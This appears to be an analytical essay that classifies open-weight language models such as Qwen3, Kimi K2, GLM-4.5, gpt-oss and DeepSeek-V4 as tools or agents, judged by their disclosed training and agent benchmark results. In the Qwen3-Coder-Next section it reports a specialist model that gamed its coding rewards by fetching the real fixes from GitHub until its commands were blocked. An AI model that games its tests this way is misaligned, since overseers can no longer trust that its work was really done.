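In an experiment with the 8B model on mathematics and code, reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800. Because distillation took only a tenth of the GPU hours, more makers will surely train their small models this way, so the rules need to say how to classify distilled models.

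| BFCL, version 3 | Post-training | Thinking | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | four stages | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | four stages | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | distillation | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | distillation | 70.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 68.1 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 65.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | distillation | 56.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | distillation | 46.4 | 44.1 |

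For comparison, DeepSeek distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from R1, which couldn't use tools, and that model scored 21.5. A student can apparently learn tool use from a teacher that has it. But this doesn't show that the students learned anything from the teachers' environment RL, since Qwen3-32B did nearly as well on this test before that stage.

### Does a student inherit its teacher's class?

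One answer is no, because the Qwen team never rewarded Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-8B for the outcomes of whole runs, which makes both tools under the strict rule. This fits the treatment of DeepSeek's 70B distilled model, which kept the marks of Llama 3.3 because DeepSeek built it from Llama's weights. A Qwen3 student model likewise starts from its own base model and takes none of its teacher's weights.

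The argument for the opposite answer is that distillation is meant to make the student match its teacher. If the sum above fell to zero on every kind of task, the two would produce the same text with the same probabilities, and it would be strange to call one a tool and the other an agent. On this view Qwen3-8B is agentic under the strict rule, which seems reasonable for a model that comes within three points of both teachers in thinking mode. But Qwen3-0.6B had the same training, so it would be agentic too, even though it scores slightly below the 47.8 of Qwen2.5's 1.5B chat model. The rule could let only students that imitate well inherit their teachers' class, but that would need a pass mark, and the rule would then be sorting models by ability.

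It is also hard to limit which models inherit the agentic label. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* contains 258,134 recorded runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, Alibaba's large coding agent, of which 155,144 succeeded, and anyone can train a model on them. If imitating an agentic teacher were enough to make a model agentic under the strict rule, every model trained on these runs would qualify, and the strict rule would include nearly the same models as the middle rule.

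So "no" is the better default, but it gives a "no" on marker C even to Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built specifically for coding agents. The abstract of *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) mentions learning from environment feedback through reinforcement learning (RL), but nobody describes putting the released weights through that process. According to the detailed account, the team first gave the model supervised training that included recorded agent runs, then trained four specialists from that version. The software engineering specialist had environment RL on real repositories. The team then distilled all four specialists back into the supervised version to produce the released model.

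The strict rule puts Qwen3-Coder-Next in the tool class with Llama 2-Chat, even though Qwen3-Coder-Next repaired between 70.6% and 71.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, depending on the agent loop. DeepSeek V3.2, which has more than eight times as many parameters, repaired between 67.2% and 72.6% in the same loops.

This classification can miss behavior that a model develops during training. The specialist's average run grew from 50 turns to 130 as training went on. The specialist also learned to fetch the real fix from GitHub instead of working it out, and did so until the team blocked the commands it used. The released model may have acquired the specialist's tendency toward long runs.

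The strict rule is useful for recording how a maker trained a particular set of weights, but it shouldn't be the only rule in a search for agents. The middle rule classifies Qwen3-Coder-Next correctly, because the team describes a large set of multi-step tool-calling examples. It can't classify Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-0.6B, because the Qwen3 report doesn't say whether the distillation prompts included tasks with tools. Marker D suggests that both lean towards agentic. Qwen's card for the 8B model claims "expertise in agent capabilities", and the card for the 0.6B model, copied in FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Highlights*, says that Qwen3 "excels in tool calling". But the team uses the same sales text for much larger models, so it's weak evidence about the smallest one.

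### Two modes in one file

Each of the April chat models can answer with or without long reasoning. The user switches by typing `/think` or `/no_think`, and a developer can turn reasoning off in the chat template. The training doesn't support classing the quick mode as a tool and the thinking mode as an agent, since both modes come from the same weights and the team's tool-use score after stage 4 was a point higher with reasoning off. Splitting the modes would also make a model's class depend on a setting, the same problem that a reasoning marker would have had with DeepSeek V3.1.

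In July 2025 Alibaba gave up the combined design and said it would train "Instruct" and "Thinking" models separately to get the best quality, according to a statement quoted in ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. It split the 30B-A3B model the same way, as Willison noted at the time. Junyang Lin, the former Qwen team lead, later wrote in *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* that merging Instruct and Thinking is "much easier to describe than to execute well", and that the hard part is the data.

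The July models, labelled 2507, are separate releases and need their own marks. Qwen's card for the 235B Instruct version shows clear gains over the April model run with reasoning off. The τ²-bench score rose from 64.9% to 74.6% on retail tasks, from 36.0% to 50.0% on airline tasks and from 24.6% to 32.5% on telecom tasks. The card's only explanation of how the team achieved this is the line "Pretraining & Post-training". It cites the Qwen3 report, but that came out in May and describes the April weights.

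Alibaba probably kept environment RL in its flagship's training in July, since it was expanding the use of environment RL for its coding model at the time. Marker C is therefore "probably yes" for the 235B pair. The same reasoning doesn't work for the 30B-A3B pair, because the April version had only distillation.

### Images, audio and code

Qwen3-VL, which also takes images and video, comes in six sizes from 2B to 235B-A22B, with thinking and non-thinking variants. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team added examples of agents operating screens to the training data. Post-training used supervised examples, then distillation from stronger models, then reinforcement learning, some of it over several turns with tools. Because reinforcement learning came after distillation, even the small versions may have been trained with it directly, unlike the small text-only Qwen3 models.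 Marker C is "probably yes", with more doubt for the small sizes.

The question of inheritance also applies to Qwen3-Omni, which handles audio as well. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-step distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, then training with rewards from automated evaluators.

Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B is the easiest member of the family to sort. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Cutting-Edge AI Coding Model Qwen3-Coder* credits its performance partly to "long-horizon reinforcement learning (agent RL)", in which the model solved problems over many steps using outside tools. In a post quoted by Willison, the Qwen team says it built a system that can run 20,000 environments in parallel. That figure is the system's capacity, so it doesn't show how many different tasks the model practised on.

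Base models usually belong at the tool end, and the three stages of base training in the Qwen3 report contain no reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Coder-Next is again an exception. Its team added multi-step agent runs, generated by Qwen3-Coder-480B, late in base training and published a base version alongside the chat version. If the base version includes that late training, which seems likely, it is agentic under the middle rule even though it has never had ordinary chat training.

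### The marks

Marker A is "yes" for all the chat models. Qwen's own agent software uses one tool-call template and supports Qwen3, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-Coder.

| Release | A: format | B: tool examples | C: environment RL | Broad rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base models | no | unknown | no | unsettled, probably tool | unsettled, probably tool | tool |
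| Qwen3-32B, 235B-A22B (April) | yes | unknown | yes | agentic | agentic | agentic |
| Qwen3-0.6B to 14B, 30B-A3B (April) | yes | unknown | no, but teachers yes | agentic | unsettled, leans agentic | tool |
| 235B-A22B Instruct and Thinking 2507 | yes | unknown | probably yes | agentic | probably agentic | probably agentic |
| 30B-A3B Instruct and Thinking 2507 | yes | unknown | unknown | agentic | unsettled, leans agentic | unsettled |
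| Qwen3-VL | yes | probably multi-step | probably yes | agentic | probably agentic | probably agentic |
| Qwen3-Omni | yes | unknown | unknown | agentic | unsettled | unsettled |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | yes | unknown | yes | agentic | agentic | agentic |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (chat) | yes | multi-step | no, but one teacher yes | agentic | agentic | tool |

### Families and files

A rule that sorted whole families would put all these models in one class. Classifying the family by its most agentic member would subject Qwen3-0.6B to the same requirements as a coding agent with 800 times as many parameters, while classifying it by its least agentic member would exempt the coding agent. A developer could also change a model's class by giving it a different family name, since only branding makes Qwen3-Coder a Qwen3 model rather than the first of a new line.

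Sorting file by file avoids this, but it needs evidence about each file, and five of the nine rows above contain an "unknown" or a "probably" under marker C or under the rules that depend on it. A workable compromise, used in the table, is to group releases that had the same training according to one document. The six distilled models of April can share a row because a single passage describes the training of all six. The July models can't go in either April row until Alibaba says how it trained them.

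Even then, the evidence is often published separately from the weights. The European Open Source AI Index found that the model card for Qwen3-Coder-480B consists mainly of instructions for use, and found no datasheet. The preprint it lists is the Qwen3 report, which came out in May, two months before the model. The "yes" on marker C for Alibaba's most heavily agent-trained model of 2025 therefore depends on a launch announcement, and someone with only the downloaded files would probably have to mark it "unknown".

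## What places Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss in the agentic class?

In July and August 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, Z.ai released GLM-4.5 and OpenAI released gpt-oss, all open-weight models promoted for agent work. All three fairly clearly count as agentic under the broad and middle rules. The strict rule is harder to apply because it requires environment RL on the released weights. Moonshot AI describes such training. Z.ai describes it mainly for intermediate models that it then merged, and OpenAI says very little about its reinforcement learning.

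### How Moonshot AI made practice tasks for Kimi K2

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any token. On Kimi's launch page, Moonshot AI wrote that the model "does not just answer; it acts". In one example on the page, K2 plans a trip to a London concert with 17 tool calls to services such as a calendar, a flight search and restaurant bookings. K2's result for marker D is "yes".

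Records of such work are rare in ordinary text, so Moonshot AI had to make its own. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes three steps:

1. Tools. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. It also generated over 20,000 synthetic tools, starting from broad categories such as financial trading and robot control and working down to particular applications.
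2. Agents and tasks. The team wrote thousands of system prompts and paired each with a different set of tools, which gave it thousands of distinct agents. It then generated tasks for each agent, with a rubric listing the criteria for success and the tool use it expected to see.
3. Trajectories. Language models took the part of users with different personalities, and a simulator took the place of the tools. Another model judged each run against the rubric, and the team kept only the runs that passed.

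Suppose one of the agents manages a smart home. The simulated user complains that the bedroom is cold, and the rubric requires the agent to read the sensor, raise the heating and check that the change worked. For that check to make sense, the simulator has to store the new setting. Moonshot AI's simulator keeps track of such changes. It is also designed to return a partial failure sometimes, so the examples include runs in which the agent has to recover.

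The team acknowledges that a simulated tool can behave differently from a real one, so for coding and software engineering it ran the agents' code in real sandboxes and used the share of passing tests as feedback. The whole process produced tens of thousands of examples for supervised training. Marker B is "yes", with multi-step examples.

K2 also gets a "yes" on marker A. The Kimi K2 report gives the full tool-call format, which assigns each call its own identifier and allows several calls in one turn. K2 sometimes breaks this format, so Moonshot AI wrote a separate program, the "enforcer", to block any token that would make a call invalid. The enforcer is not part of the weights, so people who run K2 themselves need something similar to get the same reliability.

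### Rewards for finished work

The team then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. For software engineering, they turned GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) into environments, each with a request and tests to run. The team's system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

For each problem x, K2 made several attempts, and the team lowered the average over those attempts of

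(r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − λ · log[π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x)])²

Here yᵢ is one attempt, r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for that problem, π is the model in training, π_old is the version that made the attempts, and λ limits how far π drifts from π_old. Suppose K2 tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so a successful run is 0.75 above it and a failed run is 0.25 below. The squared term is smallest when the log of the ratio of the attempt's probability under π to its probability under π_old equals r − r̄ divided by λ. Training therefore makes everything K2 wrote in a successful run more likely, including early steps such as opening the right file.

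Some runs took so long that they would have held up all the others. The team paused them and finished them in the next round of training, when the weights had changed a little.

The same stage included tasks with a single answer, such as mathematics and logic puzzles. For creative writing, which no test can score, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against a list of criteria. The team used results from the checkable tasks to keep this judging accurate.

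According to the report's abstract, K2 improved in this stage through "interactions with real and synthetic environments". The detailed account supports the claim about real environments much better than the one about synthetic environments. It presents the tool simulator as a source of supervised examples, and the only multi-step environments it describes for reinforcement learning are the software ones. Those software environments are enough for a "yes" on marker C, so K2 is agentic under all three rules.

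### What the agent tests ask

In mid-2025, Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2 scored 66.1% on τ²-bench, 76.5% on ACEBench and 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified. These benchmarks measure rather different things.

In τ²-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop, an airline or a telecoms company. It talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change records. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added the telecoms part, where the customer has tools too. The agent may have to talk the customer through changing a phone setting, then work out from the reply whether that helped. Barres and Dong found that models did significantly worse when they had to guide a user than when they controlled everything themselves.

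ACEBench has about 2,000 test items built on 4,500 software functions. Some are ordinary function calls, some contain faulty or impossible requests, and some are multi-step tasks in a sandbox. The overall score combines all three, so it is a poor way to identify agents. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older coding model, scored 79.6% overall but only 60.8% on the agent tasks. Its overall score is higher than K2's, though the two tests may have differed in detail. Watt-Tool-8B, a small model trained specifically for tool calls, scored 45.7% overall and 2.8% on the agent tasks.

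Moonshot AI reports only K2's overall score on ACEBench. It also says that ACEBench inspired its method of generating training examples, so K2 was trained on similar material.

SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 real software issues that DeepSeek used to test V3 and R1. Moonshot AI ran the benchmark both with Agentless, the fixed repair pipeline, and in an agent loop. K2 and the models it was compared with all ran without long reasoning.

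| Percentage | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V3-0324 | Qwen3-235B (April) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 70.6 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 74.8 | 81.8 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 56.5 | 39.0 | 26.5 | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 65.8 | 32.5 | 22.1 | 38.6 | 57.0 |
| ACEBench, overall | 76.5 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixed pipeline | 51.8 | 36.6 | 39.4 | 40.8 | 53.0 |
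| SWE-bench Verified, agent loop | 65.8 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 54.6 | 72.5 |

The last two rows are the most useful for telling agents from tools. K2 gained 14 points when it could choose its own steps, while V3-0324 gained 2 and Qwen3-235B lost 5. If K2's only advantage were writing better fixes, its lead over each of the other two models would be about the same in both rows.

The Qwen result is also a reason to be cautious about marker C. The April Qwen3-235B gets a "yes" on that marker, based on two sentences in Alibaba's report, yet it did worse in a loop than in a pipeline. Either its environment RL included little software work or it depended on having reasoning switched on.

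Moonshot AI tested its rivals itself, and they have scored higher elsewhere. DeepSeek reports 45.4% for V3-0324 in an agent loop, and Alibaba reports 64.9% for Qwen3-235B on the retail tasks. With DeepSeek's figure, V3-0324 would gain about 9 points from the loop, still fewer than K2. Huang and colleagues found that V3-0324 got only 7.1% on τ²-bench, but Moonshot AI's results for it in the table average 48.8%, so the low score very probably came from the set-up. R1-0528's large lead over V3-0324 in Huang and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps agents.

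SWE-bench Verified has become a less reliable measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the test "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems and solutions have entered training data. OpenAI also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about one task in six in the whole set, had tests that rejected correct fixes. The best score had by then reached 80.9%, so K2's 65.8% was strong only for its time. The comparison between pipeline and loop should be more reliable than the scores themselves, because a memorised fix would help K2 in both.

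### Agent training without long reasoning

Moonshot AI calls K2 a "reflex-grade model without long thinking". It still writes out some steps on a hard problem, but it doesn't produce long drafts as R1 does. Most of the tests limited each output to 8,192 tokens.

R1-0528 is nearly the opposite of K2. It reasons at length and, as far as DeepSeek has disclosed, was not trained in whole agent runs. *GLM-4.5* (2025) compares the two in the same agent loops. K2 fixed 65.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and R1-0528 fixed 41.4%. On terminal tasks, K2 scored 25.0% and R1-0528 scored 17.5%. R1-0528 did better on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, scoring 89.3% against the 69.6% that Moonshot AI reports for K2.

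Evidently, either reasoning training or agent training alone can produce a strong model. K2 and R1-0528 also differ in size and base training, so the comparison can't show how much of K2's lead came from its agent training. But it supports keeping reasoning out of the markers, since a reasoning marker would have selected R1-0528 and excluded K2, the better agent.

K2's lack of long reasoning may have had drawbacks. Moonshot AI warns that on hard reasoning problems, or with unclear tool definitions, K2 can write so much that a tool call gets cut off. The company also found that K2 may do worse on some tasks when tools are available but unnecessary.

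### GLM-4.5 and its experts

GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion. Both can answer with or without long reasoning. Z.ai added agent work to their training unusually early, in a phase between base training and post-training that it calls mid-training. In that phase, the models learned from concatenated code files, worked solutions and "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories".

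Z.ai post-trained GLM-4.5 in two stages. It first trained three kinds of expert model, for reasoning, agent work and general chat. Each began with a small set of supervised examples and continued with reinforcement learning. Z.ai then distilled the experts into one model by training it to reproduce millions of their answers and trajectories.

GLM-4.5's supervised agent data came from a process much like Moonshot AI's, with real and simulated tools, generated tasks, a simulated user, and judges that discarded failed runs. Some tasks needed several steps, so marker B is "yes". Marker A is also "yes", and the tool-call format has a feature that only makes sense for a coding agent. Most formats put a call's arguments in JSON, which needs a backslash before every quotation mark inside code. Z.ai used tags instead, so the model can write code almost as it appears in a file.

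Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 for agent work with reinforcement learning on web search and coding tasks. For search, it built questions that needed facts from several pages, partly by following links in a database of facts and partly by having people hide details from real web pages, and it based the reward on the final answer. For coding, the model worked on GitHub issues in a sandbox, and the reward came mainly from tests. A badly formed tool call ended the run with a reward of zero. Z.ai reports that this training also improved general tool use and terminal work, which it hadn't yet trained directly.

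Z.ai also used two rewards for function calling, and they make a good illustration of marker C:

- step by step: 1 if the call aₜ has the right format and exactly matches the correct call aₜ*, otherwise 0;
- end to end: 1 if all the calls a₁ to a_T have the right format and the task is complete, otherwise 0.

With the first reward, the model is given a fixed record of earlier calls and must reproduce the next one. Its mistakes never affect later steps, and a different but equally good call gets no reward. This is single-step training, even though the examples come from long tasks. Only the second reward counts as environment RL, because the model makes every call itself, receives the results, and can reach the goal by any route.

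### Did the released GLM-4.5 have environment RL?

However, Z.ai seems to have applied the second kind of reward only to the experts. It says that it trained separate experts for end-to-end function calling and distilled them into the main model. The web search and coding training probably belongs to the agent expert too, because it started from the "cold-start" model, Z.ai's name for an expert after its first supervised examples. The main model clearly did have reinforcement learning for general answers, following instructions, step-by-step function calls, and faults such as repetition.

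GLM-4.5 is therefore in much the same position as Qwen3-Coder-Next. To be consistent, its marker C has to be "probably no, but experts yes", and under the strict rule it is probably a tool.

It seems odd to class GLM-4.5 as a tool when its report has "Agentic" in the title, and odder when DeepSeek V3.2 is classed as an agent. Both models learned from specialist models, but DeepSeek's last round of agent training came after the specialists were merged, while Z.ai's apparently came before.

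It seems better to keep the strict rule as it is and rely on the middle rule for GLM-4.5, because the released model learned its agent skills mostly by imitation. One could instead change the strict rule to count environment RL in any expert that the maker merged into the release. The case for this is stronger than the case for Qwen3-8B, because Z.ai's experts are intermediate versions of GLM-4.5, while Qwen3-8B learned from larger models that were released separately.

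Z.ai tested both versions and several rivals in the summer of 2025:

| Percentage | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.5-Air | Kimi K2 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 79.7 | 77.9 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| τ-bench, airline | 60.4 | 60.8 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 26.4 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 49.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 69.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 37.5 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 30.2 |

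Z.ai's τ-bench scores can't be compared with Moonshot AI's because they come from the older version of the test and Z.ai rewrote the instructions for the simulated customer. The widest gap between the two companies' models is in web search. Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 for it with reinforcement learning, while Moonshot AI describes no such training for Kimi K2. GLM-4.5's long reasoning may also have helped.

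Z.ai also had people work with four models on 52 programming tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GLM-4.5 did better than K2 on 53.9% of them and worse on 28.8%. Its tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time, the highest rate of the four, but at that rate 20 calls in a row would all succeed only about 14% of the time (0.906²⁰) if failures were independent. A model that does well on long tasks must therefore be able to recover from failed calls, which a test of single calls doesn't measure.

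### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with 117 and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes three kinds of tool that the models learned to use in post-training:

- a browser, with one function for searching and another for opening pages;
- a Python notebook that keeps its variables from one call to the next;
- any functions that a developer describes in the prompt.

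The card documents the format for all of them. The format lets a model make a call while reasoning, read the result and continue. OpenAI also says it designed the models for "agentic workflows", so markers A and D are "yes". Marker B is almost certainly "yes" with multi-step examples, because a model that searches the web usually has to read the results before it can choose a page to open.

Marker C depends on combining statements from three documents. In its four-sentence main account of post-training, the card says that OpenAI used reinforcement learning techniques "similar" to those for its o3 model, and that this taught the models to reason and use tools. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) compares the process to that for o4-mini and mentions a "high-compute RL stage". These comparisons matter because OpenAI (2025), announcing o3 and o4-mini in April, says that it "trained both models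 to use tools through reinforcement learning".

Together, these statements make it very likely that gpt-oss used tools during its reinforcement learning, but they don't establish that OpenAI rewarded the outcome of whole runs. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or the length of the runs, and it doesn't describe the reward. It could have scored single calls, as Z.ai did in its step-by-step training, but that seems unlikely for a model that can keep going as long as gpt-oss can. In an example on the launch page, gpt-oss-120b looks for leaked details of its own design, makes one search, and then calls the browser 27 more times before it answers.

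The card clearly describes environment RL only for models that OpenAI didn't release. To find out what an attacker could do with the weights, OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss-120b "end-to-end for web browsing" and another on hacking challenges. The public version may have had less of this training, or OpenAI may have been adding to what was already there. Marker C is "probably yes", and gpt-oss is probably agentic under the strict rule.

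### Reasoning effort as a setting

Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort with a few words in the system prompt. The settings show how much reasoning contributes to agent work when the weights stay the same:

| Percentage | 120b, low | 120b, high | 20b, low | 20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, no tools | 56.3 | 95.8 | 42.1 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9 | 62.4 | 37.4 | 60.7 |
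| τ-bench, retail | 49.4 | 67.8 | 35.0 | 54.8 |
| τ-bench, airline | 42.6 | 49.2 | 32.0 | 38.0 |

High reasoning effort added 40 to 50 points in mathematics, 15 to 23 in bug repair and only 6 or 7 on the airline tasks. The smaller model scored highest on the airline tasks at medium effort, at 42.6%. Reasoning helps gpt-oss as an agent, but much less evenly than in mathematics. Tools don't always help either. At low effort, the smaller model's rating in competition programming fell from 1366 to 1251 when OpenAI gave it a terminal.

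### Base models and a small agent

| Release | A: format | B: tool examples | C: environment RL | Broad rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | yes | multi-step | yes | agentic | agentic | agentic |
| Kimi-K2-Base | no | unknown | no | unsettled, probably tool | unsettled, probably tool | tool |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air | yes | multi-step | probably no, but experts yes | agentic | agentic | probably tool |
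| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | yes | almost certainly multi-step | probably yes | agentic | almost certainly agentic | probably agentic |

Moonshot AI published Kimi-K2-Base on the same day as the agent model, for people who want to do their own post-training. It has the same number of parameters and was trained on the same 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge, but without the simulated trajectories or reinforcement learning described above. Moonshot AI tested it only on knowledge, code and mathematics. A law that classified "Kimi K2" as an agent would also cover this base model, which, as far as its maker discloses, can only continue text.

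Whether a GLM-4.5 base model counts as a tool or an agent depends on when Z.ai saved it. The company's report gives scores for a GLM-4.5-Base saved at the end of base training, before the model had been trained on any instruction data. That version is probably a tool. A version saved after mid-training would have been trained on the agent trajectories, so it would be agentic under the middle rule even without post-training.

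OpenAI released no base model for gpt-oss, so anyone building on it has to start from weights that already have the tool training. Derivatives of gpt-oss therefore start out as agentic under the broad and middle rules. People who build on K2 can start from either the base model or the tool-trained weights.

These models have since had successors, including Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, which *GLM-5* (2026) presents as a model for "agentic engineering".

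The three makers' 2025 models also differ in how much memory they need. Even at 4 bits per weight, K2 would take up about 520 gigabytes, far more than a personal computer has. gpt-oss-20b takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. At high effort, it repaired 60.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, less than 2 percentage points behind the larger gpt-oss model. That is also well above the result DeepSeek reported for V3-0324, which has 32 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b.

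## Which releases of 2026 are still built as tools?

Several makers of large general-purpose models described their 2026 training in detail, and none of those models is a tool in the way Llama 2-Chat was. DeepSeek-V4 fails the strict rule, but only because it learned agent work by copying models trained with environment RL. The releases that remain tools are mostly small models with one job, such as turning scanned pages into text.

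### DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5

DeepSeek published V4 in two sizes, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the training began much like V3.2's. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each on examples first and then with reinforcement learning. But it replaced V3.2's final round of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialists.

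In this last stage the student model writes its own answers, and training lowers

Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the student, πᵢ is one of the specialists, wᵢ is the weight that specialist gets, and D_KL is the same measure as in Qwen3's distillation. On a programming task the student learns mainly from the coding specialist. It may well run commands and read the results along the way, but, like the small Qwen3 models, it gets no reward for success. Marker C is therefore "no, but specialists yes", as for Qwen3-Coder-Next, and V4 is a tool under the strict rule.

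That result is awkward because V3.2 was agentic under the same rule, and DeepSeek has since put more work into agents. The company's sandbox system can run hundreds of thousands of environments at once. When tools are in use, V4 now keeps its earlier reasoning even after a new user message. DeepSeek also reports that V4-Pro performs on par with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public agent tests.

GLM-4.5 raised the possibility of changing the strict rule to count environment RL in any expert that the maker merged into the release. Under that change, V4 would again count as agentic. The changed rule is probably more useful for releases from 2026 on, but the table below keeps the original so that its marks can be compared with those for 2025.

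GLM-5 also finished with distillation but gets the opposite mark. As *GLM-5* describes, Z.ai trained the model on examples, then with reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent work and for general answers, in that order. The agent stage used more than 10,000 software engineering environments, along with terminal tasks and web searches that needed several steps. Each new stage could erode what the model had learned before, so Z.ai finally used saved versions from earlier stages as teachers. The signal for each token is

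log(π_teacher / π)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the model gives it 0.4, the signal is about 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. This is close to what DeepSeek did, but Z.ai had already trained GLM-5 itself with environment RL, so marker C is "yes".

Z.ai's supervised examples included long agent runs with mistakes. Z.ai left the mistakes in the text but excluded them from the training score, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

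"Unsettled" in the table means the documents cited here are not enough to determine the mark, though the maker may have published more elsewhere. The table omits marker A because either B or C is enough to satisfy the broad rule.

| Release | B: tool examples | C: environment RL | D: agent purpose | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash | almost certainly multi-step | no, but specialists yes | partly | almost certainly agentic | tool |
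| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled | probably agentic | unsettled |
| GLM-5 | multi-step | yes | yes | agentic | agentic |
| GLM-5.1 to 5.3 | unsettled | probably yes | probably yes | probably agentic | probably agentic |
| Kimi K2.5 | almost certainly multi-step | yes | yes | agentic | agentic |
| Kimi K3 | unsettled | probably yes | probably yes | probably agentic | probably agentic |
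| Kimi K3.1 Pro | unsettled | almost certainly yes | yes | almost certainly agentic | almost certainly agentic |
| Amazon Ergo | unsettled | unsettled | yes | unsettled, leans agentic | unsettled, leans agentic |
| Qwen3.5 to 3.8, Nemotron 3, Gemma 4, Laguna S 2.1 | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) briefly mentions generating runs for both reinforcement learning and distillation during post-training. This mention doesn't establish whether the reinforcement learning shaped V4.1-Flash's released weights or only the specialists.

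### The largest open models

Moonshot AI's product site, Kimi (2026), describes Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company released the weights with software for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 67.3 on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents.

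The evidence about training is better for K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. On Kimi, Moonshot AI describes it as K3 with far more computation spent on post-training, including joint reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". The company mentions sandboxes and a shared system for checking the quality of environments, and credits reinforcement learning for better performance on long coding tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's own test of such tasks, up from 55.95%. The company also reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Amazon (2026), a competitor, measured 63.3%, so that score at least doesn't depend much on who ran the test.

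Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as "an agentic reasoning model built for real-world work". Amazon says Ergo can carry out long tasks on its own, check the results and stop when it has finished. Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE and 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This is evidence only for markers D and E, which isn't enough to classify Ergo.

Amazon's comparison also includes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 3.7% on DeepSWE and 0.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A fault in Amazon's set-up could explain those results, but Nemotron also scored only 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA, a result Amazon took from an independent leaderboard. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, it scored 78.7 against Ergo's 86.2. These scores don't show how NVIDIA trained Nemotron, though on their own they might suggest that it is a tool.

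Outside evidence on Qwen3.8 points the other way. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to find security reports relevant to a given threat. Qwen3.8-27B opened about 11 reports per task and scored 0.93, ahead of Kimi K3 at 0.86 and just behind Claude Opus 5 at 0.96. This part of the test had no answer key, and in 18 of the 50 tasks, two AI models checking the collection did not agree on any report that described the threat. The scores therefore reflect a judgement of relevance, but they show a fairly small model working through many steps.

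It is also unclear whether Gemma 4 and Laguna S 2.1, a model from the coding company Poolside, were built as tools or agents. Gemma 4's 31B version did fairly well at a command line in the enterprise test described earlier, so it can act in a loop regardless of how Google trained it.

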